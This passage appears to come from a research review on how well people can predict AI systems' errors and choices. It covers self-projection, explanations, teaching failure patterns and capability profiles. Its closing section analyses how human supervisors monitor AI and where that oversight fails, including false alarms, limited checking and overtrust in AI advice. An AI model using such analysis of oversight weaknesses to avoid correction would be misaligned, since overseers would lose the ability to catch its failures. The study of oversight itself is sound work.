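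Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people don't mind an unusual pattern of errors if they can easily see what it is. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to notice. Calculators, for example, are far better than people at arithmetic and can do almost nothing else, but users know this and rely on them without worry. If this explanation is right, an AI that fails in a strange but obvious way may be easier to use than one whose failures look human but follow no clear pattern. The researchers propose testing this by linking the errors to something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

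Repeating the forecasting experiment with a current model would require new problems, because the model would probably solve nearly all of the 414 from TIMSS, leaving too few failures to forecast. Counting and pointing tasks in pictures would work better, since models still fail some of them and most people find them easy. If people still assume that what is easy for them is easy for AI, they should forecast the fewest mistakes on the tasks the model fails most often.

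## Can people predict what an AI will do or choose?

Someone who lets an AI invest their savings needs to know how much risk it will take as well as whether it is competent, since a competent investor can be cautious or bold. When people predict choices like this, they mostly expect the AI to choose as people do, and especially as they would themselves.

### Choosing on someone's behalf

For their study of economic choices, He and colleagues recruited 300 American adults online in January 2025. Participants first made nine choices of their own, with small sums at stake (each token was worth a tenth of a cent), and then predicted the chatbot's choices. They saw the exact instructions the chatbot had received but didn't know which model it was. They earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice.

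In one problem, participants could wager any part of 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of getting back three times the wager and a 65% chance of losing it. In another, they could give any part of 100 tokens to a stranger, who received two tokens for each one given. The last two rows of the table come from the supplementary experiment, where the forecasts were about other people.

| Average, in tokens | Wager | Gift |
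|---|---|---|
| Participants' own choice | 32.0 | 28.9 |
| Their forecast for the AI | 36.5 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o's choice | 11.8 | 64.0 |
| Supplementary group's own choice | 31.0 | 20.7 |
| Their forecast for other people | 33.2 | 24.5 |

Participants expected the AI to wager and give slightly more than they did themselves. It wagered about a third as much and gave more than twice as much.

In all nine problems, the average forecast was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. He and colleagues measure this with

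*r = distance from forecast to human choice / (distance from forecast to human choice + distance from forecast to AI's choice)*

An r of 0 means that the average forecast equals the human average, and an r of 1 means that it equals the AI's. The values ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so in eight problems the average forecast was 8% to 20% of the way from the human average to the AI's. The wager has an r of 0.15, but its average forecast was on the opposite side of the human average from the AI's. This isn't reflected in r because the formula ignores direction.

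The gift problem suggests why people forecast other people so much better than they forecast the AI. Participants expected both strangers and the AI to give about four tokens more than they themselves gave, which was roughly right for strangers but not for the AI. The two groups took part eight months apart and differed in age, so small differences between them mean little, but the AI's gift differed from the forecast by more than 30 tokens.

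Participants' forecasts of the AI's choices also tracked their own choices. For every ten extra tokens a participant wagered, they forecast on average that the AI would wager 3.7 more. For the gift, the figure was 4.9. The same thing happened with a problem they had never played themselves, sharing 200 tokens with a stranger, so they weren't just repeating remembered answers. Those who had been generous with 100 tokens expected the AI to be generous with 200, but their wagers predicted this forecast poorly. He and colleagues call this self-projection. Participants projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly.

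Experience with AI didn't clearly help. People who used it at least two days a week were no more accurate than the rest, and their forecasts followed their own choices about as closely as other people's did. The 11% of participants who had copied text from the page, some of whom may have asked a chatbot, made errors about 15% smaller.

The size of the errors depends on the model. He and colleagues gave the same problems to three other models of the time, and the four models' average wagers ranged from 12 tokens to all 100, so no single forecast for "an AI chatbot" could have been right for all four. In 5 of the 27 comparisons with the other three models, people's average forecast was closer to the model's choice than to the human one. All four models are now old, and GPT-4o had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so a current model might choose quite differently. He and colleagues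 expect self-projection to last longer than the gap between the averages, because people with different tastes can't all be right about the same AI.

### How a better AI can leave people worse off

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out what such forecasts would lead to, rather than letting participants hand over decisions. Suppose someone is deciding how much to give to a charity. The ideal sum depends on how generous the donor is and how effective the charity is, which takes effort to find out. The donor can give a usual sum, research the charity first, or let an AI decide. The AI has accurate information about the charity's effectiveness but none about this donor's generosity, and its choices are biased compared with what the average person would want.

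A wrong sum costs the donor the square of the error. If the AI is as likely to give too much as too little, the average costs of letting it decide are

*true cost = bias² + taste²*

*perceived cost = (r × bias)² + ((1 − ρ) × taste)²*

Here taste is how far the donor's ideal sum differs from the average person's, and ρ (rho) is the strength of self-projection. ρ was 0.37 for the wager and 0.49 for the gift. If r is below 1 or ρ is above 0, the AI looks better than it is, so people delegate too often.

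Suppose the usual sum is typically $10 from the ideal, which costs 100, and the donor has average tastes and an r of 0.2. An AI that misses by $60 seems to this donor to miss by only $12, at a cost of 144, so the donor doesn't use it. If developers improve the AI until it misses by $40, it seems to miss by $8, at a cost of 64. The donor will now let it decide whenever research would cost more than 64, although the AI's true cost is 1,600. The improvement leaves the donor worse off because the AI now seems worth using.

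Self-projection can similarly favour people with unusual tastes. Suppose an AI has no bias and donors expect its choice to lie 40% of the way from the average to their own ideal sum (ρ = 0.4). A donor whose ideal is $15 above average expects the AI to miss by $9, a squared loss of 81, and may delegate even though the true loss is 225. A donor whose ideal is $20 above average expects a miss of $12. This loss is larger than the loss from giving the usual sum, so the donor keeps the decision.

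These losses assume that donors never check what the AI proposes. A real donor might well notice a sum that was $40 too high, even without knowing the exact ideal amount. The model fits best where an AI acts without asking and its user rarely looks at the results.

### Ability and taste

In the trivia study, people without feedback rated an AI well above themselves, and their estimates for it barely depended on how well they thought they had done. In contrast, participants in the study by He and colleagues made predictions close to their own choices. The two results are compatible if people treat an AI's ability and its preferences differently. Most people have some reason to think a computer knows more facts than they do, but no obvious reason to expect it to be more generous or more cautious.

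In He and colleagues' survey, participants who agreed that AI makes better decisions than people on average projected their own preferences onto the AI just as much as other participants did. This is partial evidence that a high opinion of an AI's ability doesn't stop people from using themselves as a guide to its preferences. The instructions may also have encouraged projection, since people might expect a chatbot that acts for a human user to choose what a human would.

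In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three, against two other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should pick about 33, but a player who expects the others to pick 33 should pick about 22, and so on down to 0.

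The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against the chatbots, and the share who picked 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 who picked 0 against the chatbots, six said the chatbots would be able to reason their way to 0. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate by picking 0, so that everyone would share the prize.

Both chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, picked 50. The students had overestimated them, but this hardly hurt their results, because any number below 50 beats two players who both pick 50. Some of the difference may also come from practice, since everyone played against people first. In the three sessions where students had already played several rounds before the human version of this game, the difference was only four points and could be due to chance.

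Participants in a study by He and colleagues made the opposite mistake in a version of the same game. They picked 51 on average and forecast that the AI would pick 49, but GPT-4o picked 24. An average near 50 suggests that many of them didn't see why a lower number is better, so they had no reason to expect a clever AI to pick one. The students, who mostly studied quantitative subjects, probably did see why. If this explanation is right, people expect an AI to outperform them only when they know what a better performance would look like. That is easy to know in a quiz, where a better player gets more answers right.

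### Predicting moves and labels

People also use themselves as a guide when they predict an AI's next move. In Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, a random guess about the AI's target had a 25% chance of being right. At 4 of the 14 decision points, at least three-quarters of the people who saw no explanations predicted the target correctly. At several others, people did no better than random guessing. At one of these, about three-quarters of participants expected the AI to attack an enemy tank that was threatening its allies, but the AI attacked a different enemy. People didn't improve over the 14 decisions. The study had no human player for comparison, so it can't show whether a person's moves would have been easier to predict.

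Earlier research on image recognition had seemed more encouraging. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people pictures designed to fool a classifier, a program that gives each picture a label. One was a golden blob that the program had labelled a bagel. When people had to choose between the program's label and a random one, they picked the program's 74% of the time.

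Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this success depended on the alternatives. When people had 48 labels to choose from, they picked the program's only 10% of the time, compared with 2% expected by chance. People also chose from four labels that all suited the picture's colours or shapes, such as "volcano", "missile", "lighter" and "table lamp" for an orange curve. They picked the program's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. They could rule out labels that looked nothing like the picture, but couldn't tell which of the plausible ones the program had chosen.

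Zhou and Firestone also asked a separate group to label the pictures for themselves, without mentioning a machine. This group agreed with the program just as often, about 10% of the time with 48 labels to choose from. Trying to think like the machine apparently didn't help people match its labels any better than saying what the pictures looked like to them.

For *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote ten simple programs that moved around a grid by fixed rules, such as patrolling the walls clockwise. Ten people then acted out the same routines. Predictors watched 20 steps by a person or a program and forecast the next five.

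Jha and colleagues tested whether their forecasting software could match people, and did not focus on whether people predicted the programs or the human players better. The software was about as accurate as people for both kinds of performer, and over several steps it predicted 52% of the programs' moves but only 33% of the human players'. People therefore probably found the programs easier to predict too, which would be the reverse of the moon-landing result. Being artificial doesn't by itself make a performer hard to predict. A program that repeats a simple rule has a habit that is easy to spot, while a person acting out the same rule will sometimes stray from it.

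### What watching an AI can't settle

Most of these predictors had seen very little of the AI. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how well an ideal observer could predict an AI's choices after something changes in the environment where it trained. They assume that the AI has an internal model of how its actions affect the world and always takes the action with the best expected result according to that model. Before the change, the model correctly predicts the effects of every action. The observer knows the AI's goal and has complete data on the results of each action before the change, but can't look inside the model.

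Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible actions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The observer can rule out an action if it would be a mistake under every internal model that fits the data. If the AI has only two actions to choose from, the two definitions are equivalent.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Recovery depends on the treatment, the patient's blood pressure and other things that nobody records. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient. The AI then starts treating people who also take another drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows which treatments would work for each type, along with two possible internal models for the new situation.

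| Patient type | Blood pressure before | Works before | Works after, model 1 | Works after, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |
| **Recover with A** | | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Recover with B** | | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Before the change, the AI prescribes B. Afterwards, it will still prescribe B if it has model 1, but it will switch to A if it has model 2. Both models fit everything the observer has seen, since they differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen with good blood pressure. More data from the original patients wouldn't help. The patients who already had good blood pressure may differ from the others in ways that affect which treatment works. So although B worked for all of them and A for only half, B may not remain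 the better choice after the change.

To rule out A, the observer has to show that B would be better even if B failed for all the patients whose blood pressure has changed and A worked for all of them. In the example, B would cure 40% of patients and A 80%, so the observer can't rule out A. If 90% of patients had already had good blood pressure, with the same cure rates among them, B would cure at least 90% and A at most 55%, so the observer could be certain that the AI would prescribe B. An AI is therefore more predictable in a new environment if the new conditions were already common in the old one. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the earlier data.

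In some ways, these assumptions make the observer's task too easy. A real AI's internal model may be slightly wrong even about familiar conditions, or the AI may pursue something that only resembles its stated goal. Either leaves more possible actions for the observer to consider. But the proofs are about predicting with certainty, and an observer who can't be certain may still guess right most of the time.

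The mathematics would also apply to a human doctor who fits the same assumptions. People can still predict one another in new situations, probably because they assume that others would fill gaps in their knowledge much as they would themselves. Participants in a study by He and colleagues made a similar assumption about an AI, which led them to expect far too small a gift. Testing the medical AI on patients who take the second drug is safer, although it would leave the same uncertainty about a third drug.

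## Do feedback and explanations make an AI easier to predict?

When people lack better information about an AI, they predict its behavior from what they would find hard or would choose themselves. Better information could come from the AI's past results, its own explanations, lessons about where it tends to fail, or measurements of its underlying abilities. Any of these could make people feel better informed without making their forecasts more accurate.

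### Track records

In the trivia study, people who saw an AI's score after each set of 12 questions soon overrated it less. Users often have only a short run of successes and failures to judge from, and they may interpret the same run differently depending on who they think produced it.

In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 24 sequences of eight results to each of 900 people recruited online. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the ninth result being a success. Three groups saw the same sequences but were told different things about where the results came from. The first group was told that AI models had predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, the second that people had made the predictions, and the third that the results were rolls of a die, which succeeded if they beat a hidden threshold.

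The table shows differences, in percentage points, in the share of people who expected a success. The first column compares sequences of mostly successes with sequences of mostly failures. The second compares sequences in which the successes came late with the same sequences in reverse order.

| Supposed source | Mostly successes | Successes came late |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | +61 | about 0 |
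| AI models | +56 | about 0 |
| Die | +30 | −14 |

Past success raised expectations most for humans and least for the die, with AI in between. People also thought the die was due for a failure after a run of successes, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. They showed little sign of this with AI or humans.

The five-point difference between AI and humans is less certain than the difference between AI and the die. A test using one score per person showed that the five-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), while a regression on all 19,440 decisions found strong evidence for it (p < 0.001). The regression accounted for differences in how optimistic people were, but not in how strongly they reacted to past success, so it probably overstates the evidence.

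The experiment can't show whether track records improved anyone's forecasts, because Herold and colleagues chose the ninth results so that the most common answers would usually be right for half of the participants and wrong for the other half. In the AI group, this choice, rather than skill, explains why participants got 16.5 of 24 right on average when the common answers were usually right and 8 when they were usually wrong.

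In the die game, if the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to six, a die that has succeeded in six of eight rolls has about a 70% chance of succeeding again, and one that has succeeded in two of eight has about a 30% chance. The record was therefore a good guide to the die. It was probably a much worse guide to the share predictions, where day-to-day luck plays a large part. Yet people relied on the record about twice as much for the share predictions, presumably because they took a good record as a sign of skill.

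Luck also affected which performer people wanted to forecast next. Participants learned how many of their forecasts had been right and then chose an AI or a human for one last sequence. In the AI group, 65% of those with favourable results stayed with the AI, compared with 47% of the others. In the human group, 25% of those with favourable results stayed with the human, compared with 12% of the others. Herold and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups in how much the feedback affected this choice.

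### Asking the AI to explain itself

To test whether a chatbot's explanations make it easier to predict, researchers measure simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's output on a new input. In the first phase, the predictor sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts its answer to a changed version of the question. In the second phase, the predictor also sees the model's explanation of its original answer and predicts again. The gain in accuracy shows how much the explanation helped. An explanation can improve predictions even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

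Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models. The test used 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered, with seven changed versions of each.

In one item, GPT-4 had answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. In the changed question, someone had modified the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. Without an explanation, a predictor might forecast "yes" because the change seems to remove the obstacle. GPT-4 had explained that Oscars and pins differ in shape and weight, which supports that forecast, but also that Oscars are meant to honour acting and would probably be damaged by the game, which supports "no". The explanation doesn't show which reason would decide the answer once the shape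 was right, so a predictor could feel better informed after reading it without being any closer to the correct forecast.

The table shows how often the volunteers were right.

| How the question changed | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten freely by a language model | 53% | 53% |
| New "if" condition, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
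| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Word of degree changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain is about seven more correct forecasts in 350. If we treat the forecasts as independent, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 9. Comparing each person's two forecasts of the same question would narrow this range, but accounting for differences between people would widen it, because there were only 28 of them. The study is good evidence against a gain of 20 points for people like these, but we can't tell from it whether there is a small benefit or none. Everyone made their first forecast without the explanation, so some of the gain may come from thinking about the question twice.

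Hong and Roth write that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and language models. For people, that is too strong.

The volunteers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. On a five-point scale, it went from 3.21, a little above "moderately confident", to 4.38, between "confident" and "very confident", although they were still wrong more than a third of the time. Some explanations led volunteers to change a correct forecast to a wrong one. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

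An explanation can also mislead readers if the model's later answers don't match it. If a chatbot says that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim, a reader will expect it to say that starfish swim too. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, checked how often GPT-4 Turbo's output matched its explanations when it wrote longer texts. GPT-4 Turbo itself split each explanation into the separate elements that a reader would expect to see again, and human annotators checked whether these appeared in what it wrote for a new input. They found 81% to 89% of the expected elements in news summaries, but only 51% to 59% in medical suggestions. The annotators checked finished texts rather than predicting them, but their figures suggest how often a reader who relied on the explanations would predict correctly.

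### Language models as stand-ins for people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so many researchers use language models as predictors. Explanations look more useful in these tests than in tests with people. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), every tested model's explanations helped other models forecast its answers, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong forecasts.

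Hong and Roth also gave their test to two language models. The average gain was about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger, compared with 2 for people. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose.

An explanation can raise a model's accuracy mainly by making it more willing to guess. On one set of questions, an explanation raised the share the weaker model got right from 48% to 81%. The share it was willing to guess on rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy when it did guess rose from 84% to 88%. The models' forecasts also matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

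A language model may be able to predict another program's outputs without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how simpler programs would label texts, for example whether a program would label a short biography as that of a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The programs had labelled half of the test texts wrongly, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Given only a description of the task and the names of the labels, the language models scored above 70% on several sets of texts, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the programs. Explanations added little to their accuracy.

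Replacing the labels with names such as "Class_1" stops a predictor from simply doing the task, but an explanation can then help just by revealing what those names stand for. Poché and colleagues wrote a dummy explanation that gave only the real label behind each name and nothing about how the program worked, and it beat every real explanation of the same type. They tested only fairly small predictor models, and larger ones might make better use of explanations.

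Explanations may also help for reasons that have little to do with the model being explained. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini forecast how three small models would answer questions about a passage of text. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while seeing a justification written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. But reasoning from one of the models, Llama, raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama and by an average of 18 for the other two. About three-quarters of that benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage that would help predict any of these models. Hong and Roth leave open how closely such results match what people would do.

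Explanations do not always make language models easier to predict. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and tested what caused it. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code that used the names "max" and "min", but it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". AI predictors then had to say whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Some could use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools made their forecasts more accurate than reading the conversation alone.

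A language model can find clues in a long explanation that a person would miss, or it may already have information that a person could get only from the explanation. Its results could therefore overstate or understate how much an explanation helps people. The only way to find out is to test people on the same items, with the same rules about guessing.

### Teaching people where an AI fails

People could also learn simple rules about an AI's weaknesses, such as not to trust it with a certain kind of equation. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a rule is worth teaching:

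*coverage = errors on this kind of question / all the model's errors*

*error ratio = wrong answers on this kind of question / right answers on it*

The rule misses most errors if its coverage is low, and it leads people to distrust many correct answers if its error ratio is low.

Stringham and colleagues looked for kinds of school mathematics problem that a model gets wrong at least one time in three (an error ratio of at least 0.5). GPT-3.5 had five, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. Someone who learned to spot that kind of problem perfectly would still have no warning of almost 90% of GPT-4o's errors. Learning such patterns may be even less useful for current models, which often fail one question and pass others that are nearly identical.

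Stringham and colleagues showed 20 people 20 multiple-choice questions and asked whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each one. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them got better at anticipating when the model would be wrong, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009). The average gain was 20 percentage points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 for those with it.

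The results varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Accuracy rose in most subjects but fell in four. Stringham and colleagues think people in those four subjects applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't really fit. A description is easy to use when it names a subject, such as elementary mathematics, and harder when the user has to decide whether a question belongs to some broader type.

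This is the section's clearest evidence that people's forecasts can improve, but it comes from a small study of doctoral students and their friends. The researchers first tried online workers, but many didn't follow the instructions. No comparison group judged the questions twice without teaching. Some participants may also have become warier of the model in general, which would improve their accuracy on the questions it got wrong without helping them tell those questions from the others.

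### Better forecasts without better results

Stringham and colleagues took their questions and descriptions from a 2023 experiment by Hussein Mozannar and others. In that experiment, teaching didn't raise the number of questions people answered correctly with GPT-3.5's help.

Both results can be true because a user can know that an AI will be wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose an AI answers 60 of 100 four-choice questions correctly, and a user who trusts it completely also gets 60. After some teaching, the user sets aside 30 questions as too risky for the AI, which would have got 20 of them wrong and 10 right. The user now correctly predicts the AI's result on 70 questions instead of 60, because they caught 20 failures and the AI is right on 50 of the 70 questions they left to it. Their final score, though, depends on how many of the 30 questions they can answer correctly themselves.

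| | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts | 60 | 70 |
| Correct answers, if the user can only guess on the 30 | 60 | 57.5 |
| Correct answers, if the user knows half of the 30 | 60 | 65 |

A user who can only guess when they reject the AI's answer does worse than before, despite forecasting better, because they give up 10 correct answers and gain few in return. They might sensibly keep an answer they expect to be wrong. The forecast would be more useful if they could pass the question to an expert or leave it unanswered.

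Stringham and colleagues also suggest that the earlier teaching failed because its descriptions of GPT-3.5's weaknesses were inaccurate. When they tested the method used to produce such descriptions against known weaknesses, it scored at best 3.25 out of 5. But their own participants improved with the same descriptions, so inaccuracy can't be the whole explanation. They didn't measure how well these participants would have answered the questions with the AI's help, so no single group of people has yet shown both results.

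### Matching abilities to tasks

Rules about an AI's past failures are little help in predicting how well it will do new kinds of work. For such work, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* describes a way to measure both an AI's abilities and a job's demands.

The researchers started with almost 20,000 test questions. Two language models rated each question's demands on abilities such as memory, planning and social understanding from 0 to 5. The researchers merged abilities that tended to occur together, leaving eight. A statistical model then estimated each AI's level of each ability from the questions it passed and failed. This model works much like the item response theory used in the trivia study, but with several abilities and demands instead of one of each.

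To find out what jobs require, the researchers asked 410 employees to choose the five most important activities in their work. For each activity, the employees imagined building a robot helper, picked the five abilities it would need most and divided 100 points among them. These points become the weights in a suitability score:

*suitability = ability₁^weight₁ × ability₂^weight₂ × …*

The weights add up to 1. If an activity depends equally on memory and planning, an AI with a level of 4 in each ability gets a score of 4. An AI with a level of 16 in memory and 1 in planning gets the same score, because the square root of 16 × 1 is 4. The second AI may fail whenever the work needs much planning, but the score doesn't reflect this. The researchers describe the score as a way to compare candidates for a trial, not as a probability of success. A different setting in their formula would give more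 weight to the weakest ability.

The study didn't test whether a profile improves people's forecasts. The employees said what their own work requires but weren't asked to predict how well an AI would do it. This was deliberate, since the researchers think that experts know their own work well but may be poor at predicting an unfamiliar AI. Researchers could test whether profiles help by giving half of a group an AI's profile and the other half its average score, then asking everyone to forecast its results on new tasks.

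The profiles may also be less reliable for difficult work. None of the questions placed the highest level of demand on any of the eight abilities, and few reached the second-highest, so predicting how an AI will do on very demanding tasks would mean extrapolating from its results on easier ones.

### Does the same help work for people?

An explanation can make an AI easier to predict and still leave it less predictable than a person. The same information may also make people easier to predict, since a pilot can explain a decision and a new colleague's weaknesses are as easy to list as a chatbot's. Suppose people correctly forecast 60% of an AI's results and 68% of a person's. If explanations raise the first figure to 65% and the second to 75%, the gap widens from 8 to 10 percentage points.

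Almost none of these studies can show whether feedback or explanations would narrow or widen the gap between how accurately people predict AIs and how accurately they predict other people. The studies that gave people explanations or taught them failure patterns tested only predictions about AIs, and so did the experiment that presented an AI as a "black box" to discourage projection. The trivia study gave people feedback about both AIs and humans, but reported how much they overrated each, not how accurate their estimates were. Herold and colleagues also included both, but measured only how people's expectations changed.

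The capability profiles come closest to treating AIs and people alike, since their authors suggest that people could take a selection of the same test questions. Predictors could then see the same kind of profile for both. To test whether this closes the gap between how well people predict AIs and how well they predict other people, an experiment would need to collect forecasts for both, with and without the profiles, and compare how much the profiles improve each.

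## What does this mean for monitoring an AI and stepping in?

Kandul and colleagues measured forecasts because they wanted to know how well people can control an AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To prevent a failure, a supervisor has to see it coming.
2. People foresee an AI's failures less well than another person's.
3. They don't notice this, so they take no extra precautions.
4. Supervising an AI is therefore harder than supervising a person.

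Whether a supervisor needs to foresee a failure depends on whether it can be fixed afterwards. A driving instructor has to foresee a crash because nobody can undo one, but an editor can let a writer finish a bad article and then fix it.

The claim that AI failures are harder to foresee is based mainly on one AI and one pilot in the lunar lander experiment. It probably isn't true of every AI, since people seem to find a program that follows a simple rule easier to predict than a person acting out the same rule.

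The students may have failed to notice the difference because they got no feedback, whereas a supervisor at work sees the results of many attempts. But a supervisor who stops an action never learns whether it would have failed. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a mathematical model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because they learn the truth only in a biased sample of cases.

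Even a supervisor who forecasts well may lack control. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to prevent harm. Forecasting provides only part of that knowledge. An AI may be harder to predict than a person but easier to correct, because someone can pause a program and restore the previous day's files. But the supervisor has to be paying attention to step in. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person can't stay attentive. An AI that is harder to predict than a person is therefore harder to supervise only if everything else is equal.

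### How often would an alarm be right?

If we treat each forecast of failure as an alarm, the lunar lander results show what a supervisor with the students' abilities could expect. When the screen named the performer, the students flagged 54.2% of the AI's failures and wrongly flagged 38.4% of its successes. For the human pilot, the figures were 65.9% and 30.2%. The share of alarms that are right also depends on how often the performer fails:

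*share of alarms that are right = f × h / (f × h + (1 − f) × w)*

Here f is the share of attempts that fail, h is the share of failures the supervisor flags, and w is the share of successes the supervisor wrongly flags. The table applies this to 1,000 attempts, first with the experiment's failure rate of 40% and then with a rate of 2%.

| Performer | Failures | Failures flagged | Successes wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
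|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 400 | 217 | 230 | 48% |
| Human | 400 | 264 | 181 | 59% |
| AI | 20 | 11 | 376 | 3% |
| Human | 20 | 13 | 296 | 4% |

If failures are rare, nearly all alarms are false for both performers. A supervisor who acted on every alarm about the AI would stop 376 good landings to prevent 11 bad ones.

Stopping the flagged attempts could still be worthwhile if a crash is bad enough. Suppose that stopping an attempt always prevents a failure and does the same amount of harm whether or not the attempt would have failed. If the AI would fail in 2% of all attempts, it would fail in 2.8% of those that set off an alarm and 1.5% of those that don't. It then makes sense to stop only the flagged attempts if a failure does between 36 and 67 times as much harm as a stop. Below that range, the supervisor should never stop the AI, and above it, the supervisor shouldn't let the AI fly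 at all. The range is wider for the human pilot, from about 23 to 101 times, because the forecasts are better, so watching can change the decision in more situations.

These figures assume that the supervisor flags the same shares of failures and successes when failures are rare. Real supervisors would soon tire of false alarms and flag fewer landings, so they would also miss more failures. From the students' sensitivity (d′) of 0.40 for the AI and 0.93 for the human, we estimate that a supervisor who stopped only 5% of successful landings would catch about 11% of the AI's failures and 24% of the human's, or roughly 2 and 5 out of 20. Still, only 4% and 9% of the alarms would be right. Nobody has tested whether people are equally sensitive to rare failures.

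### Checking finished work

Much of what an AI produces does no harm until someone uses it, so a supervisor can wait for the result and inspect it. This works well for a short translation or a small piece of code with good tests, but it becomes hard when the AI produces more than anyone has time to read.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to find the mistakes an AI had made in marking 82 answers to test questions. Each person had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as using what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded. Unless people can check all of an AI's work, they still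 have to predict where its mistakes will be.

A checker also has to be able to recognise a mistake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on people who mostly couldn't. The 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, only some of the 812 participants could ask the AI for advice. The table shows the results for the participants in this experiment who had no money at stake.

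| | No AI | AI advice available |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Questions they answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence rating | 30 | 76 |

Other participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one. They asked for advice a little less often, and those with access to the AI got 17% right instead of 10%. But they were still almost as confident (74) and declined only 2% of the questions. In a later experiment, participants saw the advice without asking for it. When no money was at stake, this cut the share of questions they declined from 35% to 1%.

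The drop in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary AI advice, because the researchers made sure this advice was bad. They also didn't test wrong advice from a person, which might have had the same effect. The finding about confidence is more relevant to supervision. A supervisor who realises they don't know the answer can ask an expert or delay a decision, but people rarely admitted they didn't know once they had a fluent answer in front of them.

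### Limiting the harm

Supervisors can also let an AI make mistakes but keep them small or easy to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that this is possible for most of what AI agents currently do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled almost a million actions that its customers' agents had taken, such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. These are rough estimates because Claude classified the actions and often couldn't see what happened outside the conversation.

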